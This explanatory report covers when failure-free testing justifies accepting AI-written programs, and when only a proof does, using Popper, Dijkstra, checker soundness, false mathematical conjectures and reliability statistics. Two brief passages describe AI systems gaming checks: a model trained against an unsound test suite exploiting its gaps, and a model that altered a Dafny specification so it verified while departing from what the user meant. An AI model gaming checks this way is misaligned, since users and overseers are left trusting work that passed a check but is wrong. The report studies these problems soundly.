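# Proof and corroboration: when finding no counterexample justifies accepting an AI-generated system

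## What a failed search for errors shows, and what a proof shows

A programmer can check whether a program works by running it on examples and looking for failures, or by proving, as one proves a theorem, that no failure is possible. Testing takes little effort, and nearly everybody does it. Proof is laborious, and engineers have mostly kept it for software whose failure would be very damaging. Language models now write a good deal of code, and people usually accept it because a search for errors found none. Whether that is a good reason depends on logic that isn't specific to AI.

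A *specification* is a precise statement of the property a system should have. Most specifications have the form "for every input x, P(x)", where P(x) means that the system behaves properly on x. For a sorting program, P(x) would mean that the output contains exactly the items of x, in order. A *counterexample* is an input on which the system violates its specification. For systems that never deliver a final answer, such as servers, it can instead be a state or a whole run that violates the specification.

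### One failure against any number of passes

One counterexample refutes "for every x, P(x)". A finite number of passes does not prove it while any case remains untried, because that case may fail. Karl Popper argued in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his book on scientific method, that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white.

Popper called a theory *corroborated* if it had withstood detailed and severe tests. On his view, surviving the tests does not make a theory true, or even probable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* records an objection from the philosopher Wesley Salmon: if corroboration only reports past performance, why should anyone rely on a corroborated theory to predict what happens next? Anyone who installs a program is making that kind of prediction. Popper seems too strict here, at least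 about claims weaker than the universal claim that a program never fails. If testers draw inputs at random from the same distribution that the program will meet in use, a long run of passes justifies a conclusion about how often the program will fail, though not the conclusion that it never will. So it makes sense to keep Popper's word but drop his denial, and to define corroboration as the support, short of proof, that a universal claim gains by surviving tests that could have refuted it.

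How much support a failed search for errors provides depends on the tests. Popper counted a test as severe when the theory's prediction was highly improbable given earlier knowledge. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo instead ties severity to detecting error. On her account, passing a test counts in favour of a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were.

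Two tests with the same number of inputs can provide very different evidence. Java's standard absolute-value function returns a negative result for exactly one signed 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, because its positive counterpart is too large for that format. Vojdani (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, a lecture at the University of Tartu, compared this function with a proved model on 1,000 inputs and found one disagreement, at that value. A thousand inputs drawn evenly from all 2^32 would have included it with a probability of about one in 4.3 million, so his generator presumably favours extreme values. A tester who drew inputs evenly and saw a thousand passes would have learned almost nothing about whether the function has this error.

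Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, conceded that one can always blame the experiment rather than the theory, and he counted a theory as falsified only when somebody had found a reproducible effect that contradicts it. Software has the same problem in a milder form, because a programmer can usually repeat a failing run at will. A failed test may come from a fault in the *test oracle* (the means of deciding whether an output is right), a network connection that was down, or a specification that nobody had thought through. In Vojdani's comparison, neither program was broken. They disagreed because the model used whole numbers of any size and the Java code used 32-bit ones, and resolving this meant either weakening the guarantee or excluding the input on which they disagreed.

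### When a search amounts to a proof

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered whether exhaustive testing could show that a circuit in a machine at his university multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers correctly. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, he wrote, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be correct because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up.

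Dijkstra also wanted very high confidence in each part of a program because, if each of N components is correct with probability p, the chance that the whole program is correct is something like p^N. A program with a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

Dijkstra concluded from the multiplier example that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...", which has since become a proverb. Taken literally, the proverb is false, as Hillel Wayne points out in his newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. When there are few enough inputs, a tester can try them all. Dijkstra was objecting to testing a mechanism on only a sample of its inputs while ignoring how it works inside.

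The exact condition takes only a few steps to state. Call a search *exhaustive* if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists.

1. Suppose that an exhaustive search has ended without finding a counterexample.
2. Had there been a counterexample, the search would have found one.
3. So there is none, which is to say that P(x) holds for every x.

An exhaustive search that finds no errors proves that the system has none. If the search is not exhaustive, it could miss every error in a faulty system, so finding none is not enough to distinguish that system from a flawless one. The result only corroborates, strongly or weakly, the claim that the system has no errors.

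A function of a single 8-bit number has 256 possible inputs, so passing a test on each one proves the function correct, provided that its output depends only on the input (not on a clock or memory of earlier calls), every run ends, and the oracle is right about all 256 answers. Exhaustive testing is not practical for a function of two 64-bit numbers, which has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, it would take about 10^22 years.

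| Inputs | Number of cases | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| One 8-bit number | 256 | under a microsecond |
| One 32-bit number | 4.3 × 10^9 | 4.3 seconds |
| Two 27-bit numbers (Dijkstra's multiplier) | 1.8 × 10^16 | about 7 months |
| Two 64-bit numbers | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

The test Dijkstra considered impossible is now feasible, since a thousand testers running in parallel at that speed would finish it in five hours. Whether a given search can be a proof therefore depends partly on budget and changes as hardware improves. But every added bit of input doubles the work, and a billion machines sharing the work in the last row of the table would still need 10^13 years.

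An exhaustive search need not try every input, however. In the usual shortcut, which Wayne describes, the tester divides the inputs into classes, proves that a function that is right for one member of a class is right for all the others, and then tests one member of each. This takes few tests, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the argument about classes. Sometimes there is also a theorem that if there are any errors, some must show up below a certain input size. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, observe that a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so checking every state it can reach would settle whether it is safe. But real machines have billions of bits, so finiteness alone doesn't help. Such a check would be a proof because people would know that the list of states was complete, and in practice no tester of a real machine has a complete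 list.

### Checkers, and what makes one sound or complete

People seldom run these searches by hand. They use a *checker*: any procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate system, or gives up. Write P(s) for "system s meets its specification", that is, s behaves properly on every input, and A(s) for "the checker accepts s". Two properties of a checker matter:

- It is *sound* if A(s) implies P(s), for every s. It accepts only systems that really have the property.
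- It is *complete* if P(s) implies A(s), for every s. It accepts every system that has the property.

A checker needs some degree of both soundness and completeness to be useful, because it can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything.

A test suite is also a checker, which accepts any program that passes all its tests. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-line program to show that such a checker is unsound. The task is to decide whether a whole number is prime, and the suite's only test is that the program should answer "true" for 3. The program `return n == 3` passes this test but is wrong about every other prime. Adding tests does not make the suite sound unless they cover every possible input, because for any finite suite, a program that contains a table of the tested inputs with their correct answers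 will pass and may do anything on other inputs.

The example may look silly, but their reason for caring about it is practical. They train a language model by letting it invent programming problems and learn from its own accepted solutions. If the checker is unsound, wrong programs enter the training data, and the model can come to exploit the gaps. They therefore use Verus, a tool that accepts a program in the language Rust only when it can establish that the program meets its specification on all permitted inputs. When they dropped this check on solutions and trained on every candidate, the model's success rate at the first attempt fell by slightly more than half on each of three benchmarks. (The experiment compares a sound checker with none. How a thorough test suite would have done is a different matter.)

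Verus is sound but not complete, so it rejects some correct answers. Wilf and colleagues therefore avoided training methods that penalise rejected answers. Wayne encountered incompleteness in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, when he wrote a function that returns the item before x in a list. Dafny reported that the list might be empty, at a point where the function had already found x in it. The remedy for this false alarm was to add a hint that stated the obvious. A test would never have raised the false alarm, but it could easily have missed the real error that Dafny caught in his first version, which failed when x was the first item.

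Much of the literature on bug-finding uses "sound" and "complete" the other way round, because the claim being tested is "this program has a bug". In that usage, a tool is sound if every bug it reports is real, and complete if it reports every bug. A tool that reports every bug accepts only correct programs, so it is sound by the definitions above. If a tool raises no false alarms, it never rejects a correct program, which makes it complete by those definitions. The rest of this report uses the definitions above.

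### Why no checker handles every program

No checker, however clever, can be both sound and complete for programs in general if it must always finish. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose that there were a sound and complete checker that always finished, for the specification "every answer this program gives is right". Take any program M, and ask whether M, started without input, ever stops. Build a new program s that, on any input, first runs M and then prints a wrong answer. If M stops, s gives a wrong answer and violates the specification. If M runs forever, s never answers, gives no wrong answer, and so meets the specification. The checker would therefore accept s exactly when M runs forever, and would settle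 for every program whether it stops. Alan Turing's work of 1936 rules that out, because one could write a program that applies such a procedure to itself and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. (If the specification also requires an answer on every input, let s end with a correct program in place of the wrong answer, and the same contradiction follows.)

No tool can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish on every program, so the tools in use differ in which property they lack. Ordinary test suites lack soundness. They finish, and they raise no false alarms if the oracle is right, but they let faulty programs through. Verifiers such as Verus and Dafny lack completeness, so they may fail to verify a correct program until the programmer supplies hints. A search for violations without a time limit may never finish. If it tries every input for every number of steps, it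 will eventually expose every program that gives a wrong answer, but it runs forever on a correct program and so never accepts it.

Even a checker allowed to run forever on faulty programs could not accept all the correct programs and no others because, as Kang and Kim explain, Turing's theorem implies that no kind of finite certificate covers every program that runs forever. The remaining option is to handle fewer programs, for example only those with so few states that a machine can visit them all.

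A model trained on every known attack would search better than a random generator, but Kang and Kim prove that the same limit applies. Any computable method of proposing attacks, with any computable rule for when to stop, ends with "no violation found" on infinitely many unsafe programs. If there were only finitely many such mistakes, one could list them, correct them in a table, and have the impossible procedure.

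Kang and Kim treat assurance as all or nothing, and compare a system that has passed every test but lacks a proof to a "lucky guesser". That view seems right about proof but too harsh on evidence. If a proposer with a good record of finding deliberately planted errors finds none in a new program, the program has passed a severe test in Mayo's sense. A search by a weak proposer is not a severe test.

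As Kang and Kim note, undecidability does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct. Rice's theorem rules out only a single procedure that decides correctness for every program.

### How a proof covers cases that nobody tried

A proof is finite, and the inputs may be infinite in number. How does the one cover the other? Dijkstra has a good miniature, two statements that operate on the variables r and dd:

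`dd := dd / 2; if dd ≤ r then r := r − dd`

The claim is that if 0 ≤ r < dd holds beforehand, it also holds afterwards. The first statement halves dd and leaves r unchanged, so 0 ≤ r < 2 × dd. If dd > r, the second statement does nothing, and 0 ≤ r < dd already holds. If dd ≤ r, then dd ≤ r < 2 × dd, and the second statement subtracts dd from r, which gives 0 ≤ r < dd. These are the only two cases, and the argument doesn't depend on particular numbers, so it holds for all of them.

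Dijkstra's proof assumes that the first statement halves dd exactly. On a machine whose integer division drops the remainder, dd = 5 and r = 4 become dd = 2 and r = 2, and the claim fails. The proof is correct for exact halving, but it doesn't cover the same two lines run with other arithmetic.

Kang and Kim describe the usual proof of safety in terms of an *invariant*, a property that every step preserves, like 0 ≤ r < dd. The invariant must hold in every initial state, every step must preserve it, and it must exclude a violation. One can prove each condition from the program text without following any run to its end. Induction on the number of steps then shows that no run of any length reaches a violation.

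Finding a suitable invariant may be hard, and a search for a proof can fail just as a search for errors can. Failure leaves the question open, but success produces a finite proof that anyone can check step by step, by hand or with a *proof assistant*, which is software for writing and mechanically checking formal proofs. The proof can be checked in the same way whether a mathematician wrote it or a language model found it by guessing.

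A proof shows only that the program meets its specification. Vojdani wrote an absolute-value function with the specification that the result must not be negative, and Dafny verified it. He then replaced the body with one that always returns 0, and Dafny verified that too. Adding the requirement that the result equal either the input or its negative fixes this specification. His second example is a sorting function that must return a list in order, which an empty list satisfies whatever the input.

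Language models can widen this gap when they try to help. Vojdani describes a case from a system, built by researchers at Amazon and MIT, that turns requests into Dafny programs. The user wanted each term of a sequence to be the sum of the terms one, two and three places back, but typed four instead of three. The definition therefore referred to a term before the start of the sequence and did not verify. The model added an extra starting value instead of correcting the typo. Everything then verified, but from term number 5 onwards the sequence was not the one the user had meant. The mistake came to light because the system also translated the formal text back into plain language for the user to read.

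## Mathematical conjectures that survived long searches and were false

Mathematicians searched for counterexamples to universal claims long before anyone wrote programs, and they have since proved or refuted many of those claims. Their record therefore gives some idea of how far to trust a search that found nothing. It is also easier to interpret than the record for software, where a failure can come from outside the program, such as from a dropped network connection.

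### Two conjectures about prime factors

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. For n = 10, exactly half have an odd number: 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8. Pólya checked the conjecture up to about 1,500, and others checked it up to several hundred thousand. In 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved that it fails for some n, without finding one. Sherman Lehman found one two years later, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257. Even at the worst point in that region, numbers with an even count outnumber those with an odd count by only 829 out of about 906 million.

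Franz Mertens made a similar conjecture in 1897. It concerns the positive whole numbers up to n that aren't divisible by any square above 1, which excludes 12, for example, because it is divisible by 4. M(n) is the count of those with an even number of prime factors minus the count of those with an odd number. Mertens conjectured that M(n) lies strictly between −√n and √n for every n above 1. He had checked this up to 10,000, and by 1979 others had reached nearly 8 billion. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved the conjecture false by showing that M(n) exceeds 1.06 × √n for some n, but their proof doesn't identify any such n. János Pintz showed in 1987 that there is a violation below e^(3.21 × 10^64), a number with more than 10^64 digits. Greg Hurst later computed M(n) for every n up to 10^16 and found no violation.

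The violations are so remote because M(n)/√n behaves like a sum of many waves, each regular when plotted against the logarithm of n. The bound is broken only where many of these waves peak at nearly the same place. Hurst's calculation covers logarithms up to about 37, while Pintz's bound allows the first violation to have a logarithm as large as 3.21 × 10^64, so the calculation checked only a tiny fraction of the possible range on this scale.

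### Why small cases can mislead

The philosopher Alan Baker used cases like these to argue, in *Is There a Problem of Induction for Mathematics?* (2007), that successful instances alone give no reason to believe a claim about all numbers. The numbers that anybody has checked are all small, in the sense that almost every whole number is larger than all of them. They are therefore a biased sample, and size often matters to the properties that number theorists care about.

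Baker is right about Pólya and Mertens, but the bias from checking only small numbers doesn't always favour the conjecture. His main example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The number of ways to do this tends to grow with the number, so 10 has two (3 + 7 and 5 + 5) and 100 has six. If the conjecture fails anywhere, it is most likely to fail at a small number, which makes passing the small cases stronger evidence. Judging whether a sample favours a conjecture therefore requires knowing how the property changes with size, which can't be learned by counting instances. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that the Pólya and Mertens conjectures would both require exact numerical coincidences among the frequencies of the waves, which nobody had reason to expect. Specialists therefore had grounds to doubt both conjectures even while the computed values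 were still consistent with them.

### The Jacobian conjecture

Remoteness can't explain how long the Jacobian conjecture survived, because its counterexample fits on one line.

A *polynomial map* takes n numbers and returns n numbers, each computed from the inputs by addition and multiplication alone. Some polynomial maps have a polynomial inverse. The inverse of (x, y) → (x, y + x^2), for example, is (x, y) → (x, y − x^2). The *Jacobian determinant*, computed from the map's partial derivatives, measures how the map stretches a tiny region around a point, and is zero where the map squashes the region flat. If a map has a polynomial inverse, the determinants of the map and its inverse multiply to 1, which two polynomials can do only if both are constants. The conjecture is the converse, that every polynomial map of n complex variables whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a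 polynomial inverse.

Ludwig Kraus proposed a version of the Jacobian conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller gave it its modern form in 1939, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Stephen Smale included it in his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century. The one-variable case is easy because a polynomial with a constant nonzero derivative is a straight line. According to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Wang had proved the conjecture for maps of degree at most 2 in any number of variables, and Moh had verified it for two variables up to degree 100. Others had shown that proving it for one special family of cubic maps would be enough. Pinchuk, however, had given reason for caution by constructing a polynomial map of the real plane that takes two different points to the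 same place, even though its determinant, while not constant, is never zero.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample in three variables. He had asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to work on the problem, at the suggestion of his friend Akhil Mathew. The map takes (x, y, z) to (f, g, h), where

- f = (1 + xy)^3 z + y^2 (1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
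- g = y + 3x(1 + xy)^2 z + 3xy^2 (4 + 3xy)
- h = 2x − 3x^2 y − x^3 z

To refute the conjecture, it is enough that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that two points have the same image, since a map with an inverse can't merge points. This map merges three:

| | (0, 0, −1/4) | (1, −3/2, 13/2) | (−1, 3/2, 13/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + xy | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 4 + 3xy | 4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| f | −1/4 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 |
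| g | 0 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 |
| h | 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

All three points go to (−1/4, 0, 0).

The determinant takes longer, but it is manageable with a substitution from Gao. Put u = 1 + xy and γ = 2 − 3xy − x^2 z. Multiplying out shows that, wherever x is not 0,

- f = (u + u^2 − γu^3) / x^2
- g = (2 + 4u − 3γu^2) / x
- h = γx

One can now go from (x, y, z) to (f, g, h) in two stages and multiply their determinants.

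1. From (x, y, z) to (x, u, γ), the determinant is x × (−x^2) = −x^3, because u changes with y at the rate x and doesn't depend on z, while γ changes with z at the rate −x^2.
2. From (x, u, γ) to (f, g, h), it is 1/x^3 times a polynomial in u and γ. The constant term of that polynomial is 2, and everything else cancels: −8 + 8 for u and again for u^2, −3 + 12 − 9 for γu^2, −2 + 20 − 18 for γu^3, and 3 − 12 + 9 for γ^2 u^4. That leaves 2/x^3.

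The product is −2. The determinant is itself a polynomial, so if it equals −2 wherever x is not 0, it equals −2 everywhere.

Gao uses the tangent lines of a curve to explain how a map whose determinant is never zero can still send different points to the same place. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it, and for a suitable cubic curve a typical point of the plane lies on three. A map that takes each pair "tangent line, position along it" to the corresponding point of the plane is therefore three-to-one. Its determinant is zero on the curve, where tangents merge. Adding a third variable and a well-chosen change of coordinates cancels the factor that vanishes there and moves the places where solutions would have merged off to infinity. The final map is invertible near any one point, but it still sends the three points in the table, which are far apart, to the same place.

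Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples in every higher dimension. The two-variable case was still open in November 2026, according to Gao's revised paper and *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026). By Moh's result, any two-variable counterexample must have a degree above 100.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is small, but blind search had practically no chance of finding it. Written out in full, the map has 16 terms, and no coefficient is larger than 12. About 10^334 maps have three components with whole-number coefficients between −12 and 12 and degrees no higher than those of the counterexample, which is too many to check. Random guessing would be hopeless too. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, estimates that a typical map of this degree has 1,329 coefficients in its Jacobian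 determinant that would all have to vanish. Even three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 120 coefficients each to adjust, or 360 in total.

### How much depends on the searcher

Let q be the probability that a particular search would find a counterexample if one exists. When that search finds nothing, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds that the conjecture is false by 1 − q. If the odds start even, an unsuccessful search with q = 0.9 leaves about a 9% chance that the conjecture is false, while one with q = 0.1 leaves a 47% chance. An exhaustive search has q = 1 and brings the odds to zero, as a proof does. The length of a search matters only through its effect on q, and decades of work can leave q close to zero if people look in the wrong place or don't look for counterexamples at all.

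People mostly didn't look for a counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Arrangements based on square grids give slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. No single arrangement of points could disprove it, because it concerns all sufficiently large n. The model had to construct arrangements for infinitely many n and prove that their number of unit-distance pairs exceeds n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above 0. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves.

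Gary Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* includes an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport that gives Bloom's explanation of why people had missed the counterexample. Most people who worked on the problem shared Erdős's belief that the conjecture was true, so they tried to prove it. The model continued along paths that a person might have dismissed as a waste of time. Eighty years without a counterexample was therefore much weaker evidence for the conjecture than it appeared, because mathematicians had spent very little of that time looking for one.

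Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, described another case in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, posted on his Xena blog on 20 July 2026. In a finite group with n elements, combining any element with itself n times gives the identity. About sixty years ago, Alexander Grothendieck asked whether the same holds for *group schemes*, a generalisation of groups in algebraic geometry, and Pierre Deligne proved that it does for commutative ones. On 11 July Mathew told Buzzard that OpenAI's model Sol had found a group scheme of order 4 for which it fails. Buzzard refused to read the 12-page argument and asked for a version that the proof assistant Lean could check. Claude Fable 5 produced a 1,076-line version within four hours, and Buzzard was satisfied in less than five minutes that it proved the right statement.

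At lunch a colleague told Buzzard that such an easy counterexample only showed that people hadn't spent enough time on the question. Buzzard, who had once spent a week on it himself, thought the colleague was in denial. But the colleague may have been right about the effort, and if so, the sixty years the problem stayed open are weaker evidence for the conjecture. A problem can stay open that long while very few people work on it, and outsiders can't easily tell when this is the case.

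Some false conjectures survived serious attempts to refute them. In the forum thread where extracts from Buzzard's essay appeared, skybrian also quotes a researcher on the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, a claim about flows in networks. It stood for about 30 years until a mathematician refuted it with ChatGPT. The researcher had spent many weeks looking for both a proof and a disproof, and thought that almost every expert had tried it. If so, the experts looked for a disproof and their search still had a low q.

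Searchers other than language models can also improve on earlier ones. In 2021 Giles Gardam refuted the unit conjecture, a claim about which elements have multiplicative inverses in certain algebraic systems built from groups. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematician Disproves 80-Year-Old Algebra Conjecture* reports that the conjecture had stood for more than 80 years. Gardam's counterexample used 21 elements of a group that describes the symmetries of a crystal.

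These discoveries showed that q had been lower than people assumed, even though they didn't change what the earlier searches had covered. A program can lose corroboration in the same way. If a stronger bug-finder finds serious errors in several programs that had passed the same tests, engineers should trust those tests less for other programs too, including those with no known errors.

### The conjectures that turned out to be true

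We can't use a list of famous refutations to estimate how often a conjecture that survives a long search is false, because people remember the refutations and nobody keeps a list of the conjectures that turned out to be true. For example, others had verified Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent up to 4 million before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. The Riemann hypothesis may be another example, since Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports a claimed proof in November 2026.

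This objection is correct about frequencies. A search that finds no counterexample is still not a proof, but to judge how strongly it supports a conjecture, we need to consider the conjectures that held up as well as those that turned out to be false.

The AI results of 2026 might provide those numbers, since a laboratory can run a model on thousands of problems and count how many it solves. When OpenAI announced an earlier batch of solved problems, it didn't list the ones on which its model had failed, and Marcus complained in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics* that it had published "a numerator without a denominator". For the October 2026 batch, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model tried about 4,000 open problems and produced 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families. If each family stands for roughly one problem, the model solved about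 9% of them. That figure may be too high, since Peter Woit wrote in *Slopocalypse* that some of the proofs were wrong.

Mowshowitz's figures don't separate proofs from disproofs, so we can't tell from them what share of old conjectures are false. Separate counts would still cover only the problems the model solved, and it may find counterexamples more easily than proofs. Later that month, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI claimed to have proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit on the speed of algorithms that researchers had long assumed to hold.

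The success rate does help with the other 3,600 or so problems. A model that settles only one problem in ten, in either direction, probably has a fairly low q on a typical one, so its failure to refute a conjecture should hardly raise anybody's confidence in it. (An easy problem with an obvious place to look would be an exception.)

Even a reliable estimate of how often conjectures that survive long searches turn out to be false would not carry over to programs. Mathematicians usually conjecture something because they have a reason to think it true, such as a proof of a special case or an analogy with a theorem. A program written by a language model may have no such support. If so, it is more likely than a conjecture to be wrong before any search for counterexamples, and it remains more likely to be wrong after the same search finds none.

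## How much confidence failure-free testing gives

Nobody can calculate how likely mathematicians were to find a counterexample to an old conjecture, so the q of the previous section is always partly a guess. For random tests of a program, we can calculate q for any assumed failure rate. The *operational profile* of a program is the probability distribution of the inputs it receives in use. Suppose an input drawn from this profile makes the program fail with probability p, and a tester draws n inputs independently. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n, and the tests find a counterexample with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

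### The rule of three

If all n tests pass, statisticians usually rule out every failure rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely.

1. The result excludes p if (1 − p)^n < 0.05.
2. Taking logarithms turns this into n × ln(1 − p) < ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the result excludes every p above about 3/n.

Under the rule of three, passing all n tests puts a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. The limit is 1% after 300 tests and one in 10,000 after 30,000. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If one of the n tests fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

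The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the formula. Passing 30,000 tests on random inputs gives the same limit for a function of two 64-bit numbers as for one with only a million possible inputs.

The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above 3/n would have had at least a 95% chance of failing one or more of the tests, which makes the testing severe in Mayo's sense. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on how likely the various failure rates were before the tests.

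### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known reliability target in civil aviation is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour of operation, although the standard for certifying avionics software sets no such number for software errors. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The target is less strict than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years from just one of each aircraft's many critical systems.

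Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered several ways to shorten the test and found none that worked for flight control. Their target was a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10^10 hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

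One could also extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix errors. In the data that Butler and Finelli used, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd error alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in 10^12 runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. Even if they had seen no joint failures, that would have been weak evidence of independence. Butler and Finelli give the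 example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, even though joint failures would be about a thousand times as frequent as independence implies.

Whether testing can give enough confidence depends heavily on how often a system has to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting Butler and Finelli's target takes more than a million years of testing for a system that responds to ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that responds to a single input a month. Statistical testing is therefore far more promising for an emergency shutdown system than for flight control.

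Computing has also become much cheaper since 1993. A hundred thousand machines, each simulating flights at 100 times real speed, would complete 3 billion simulated flight hours in 300 hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that much longer tests had become feasible and said they had never claimed a fixed numerical limit. They argued that in such long tests, doubts about whether the test equipment and the oracle are right matter more than the number of tests. This seems correct, and it leaves the aviation target out of reach. To support a claim of 10^-9 per hour, a simulator must correctly simulate every dangerous situation that arises more than about once in a billion hours, and nobody has observed real flights for long enough to know what those situations are.

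### What the tests add to an earlier belief

Let t be the probability, before any tests, that a program never fails. Suppose that if it does fail, it does so at a known rate p. A program that never fails passes all n tests for certain, and one that fails at rate p passes them with probability (1 − p)^n. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after n passes that the program never fails is

t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − p)^n).

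For t = 0.5 and n = 100,000, the result depends almost entirely on p:

| Failure rate p, if the program is faulty | Chance that a faulty program passes all 100,000 tests | Probability that the program never fails, given that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 0.005% | 0.99995 |
| 10^-5 | 37% | 0.73 |
| 10^-6 | 90% | 0.525 |
| 10^-7 | 99% | 0.5025 |

A hundred thousand passes practically rule out an error that occurs once in 10,000 runs, but they provide almost no evidence against one that occurs once in 10 million.

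Large programs often contain faults that cause errors this rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single user can ignore such a fault, but if a million copies are running all the time, it will cause about 200 errors a year across them.

In reality nobody knows p, so a Bayesian spreads probability over many possible failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini did this for a tester who begins with no idea of the rate and treats all rates as equally likely. For this tester, the chance that a system survives another s hours after T hours without a failure is T / (T + s). So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another 1,000.

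They also worked out what a tester would have to believe beforehand to draw a much stronger conclusion. Suppose the system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and the tester wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million more. The tester must already have put that chance at about 46% before the test began, so the 1,000 hours raise it by only about four percentage points.

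### The probability that a system is perfect

To reach a strong conclusion about rare failures, the tester therefore has to start with a high t and have a reason for it. The record of the method that produced the program could provide one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of its k previous uses, and we had no earlier view of its reliability, it will succeed the next time with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, the chance of failure on the next use is still about 8%. Even a record of ten known successes is rare, because it is so hard to establish that any earlier product was good enough.

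In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a use for such a probability even when it is modest. They call a system *perfect* if it would never have a critical failure, however long it ran. A system can meet its specification and still not be perfect, because the specification may be wrong. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. System A ran about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of them were right. It had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, which 3,000 failure-free random tests can support with 95% confidence. System B was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

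Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby prove that the pair fails on a random demand with a probability of at most pA × pB, leaving aside hardware that wears out:

1. The pair fails only if A fails on the demand and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
3. The pair then fails exactly when A fails and B is imperfect.
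4. Once pA is known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, because imperfection belongs to B as a whole and not to any one demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

One cannot multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs in this way. If A fails on a demand, the demand is probably difficult, and B is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

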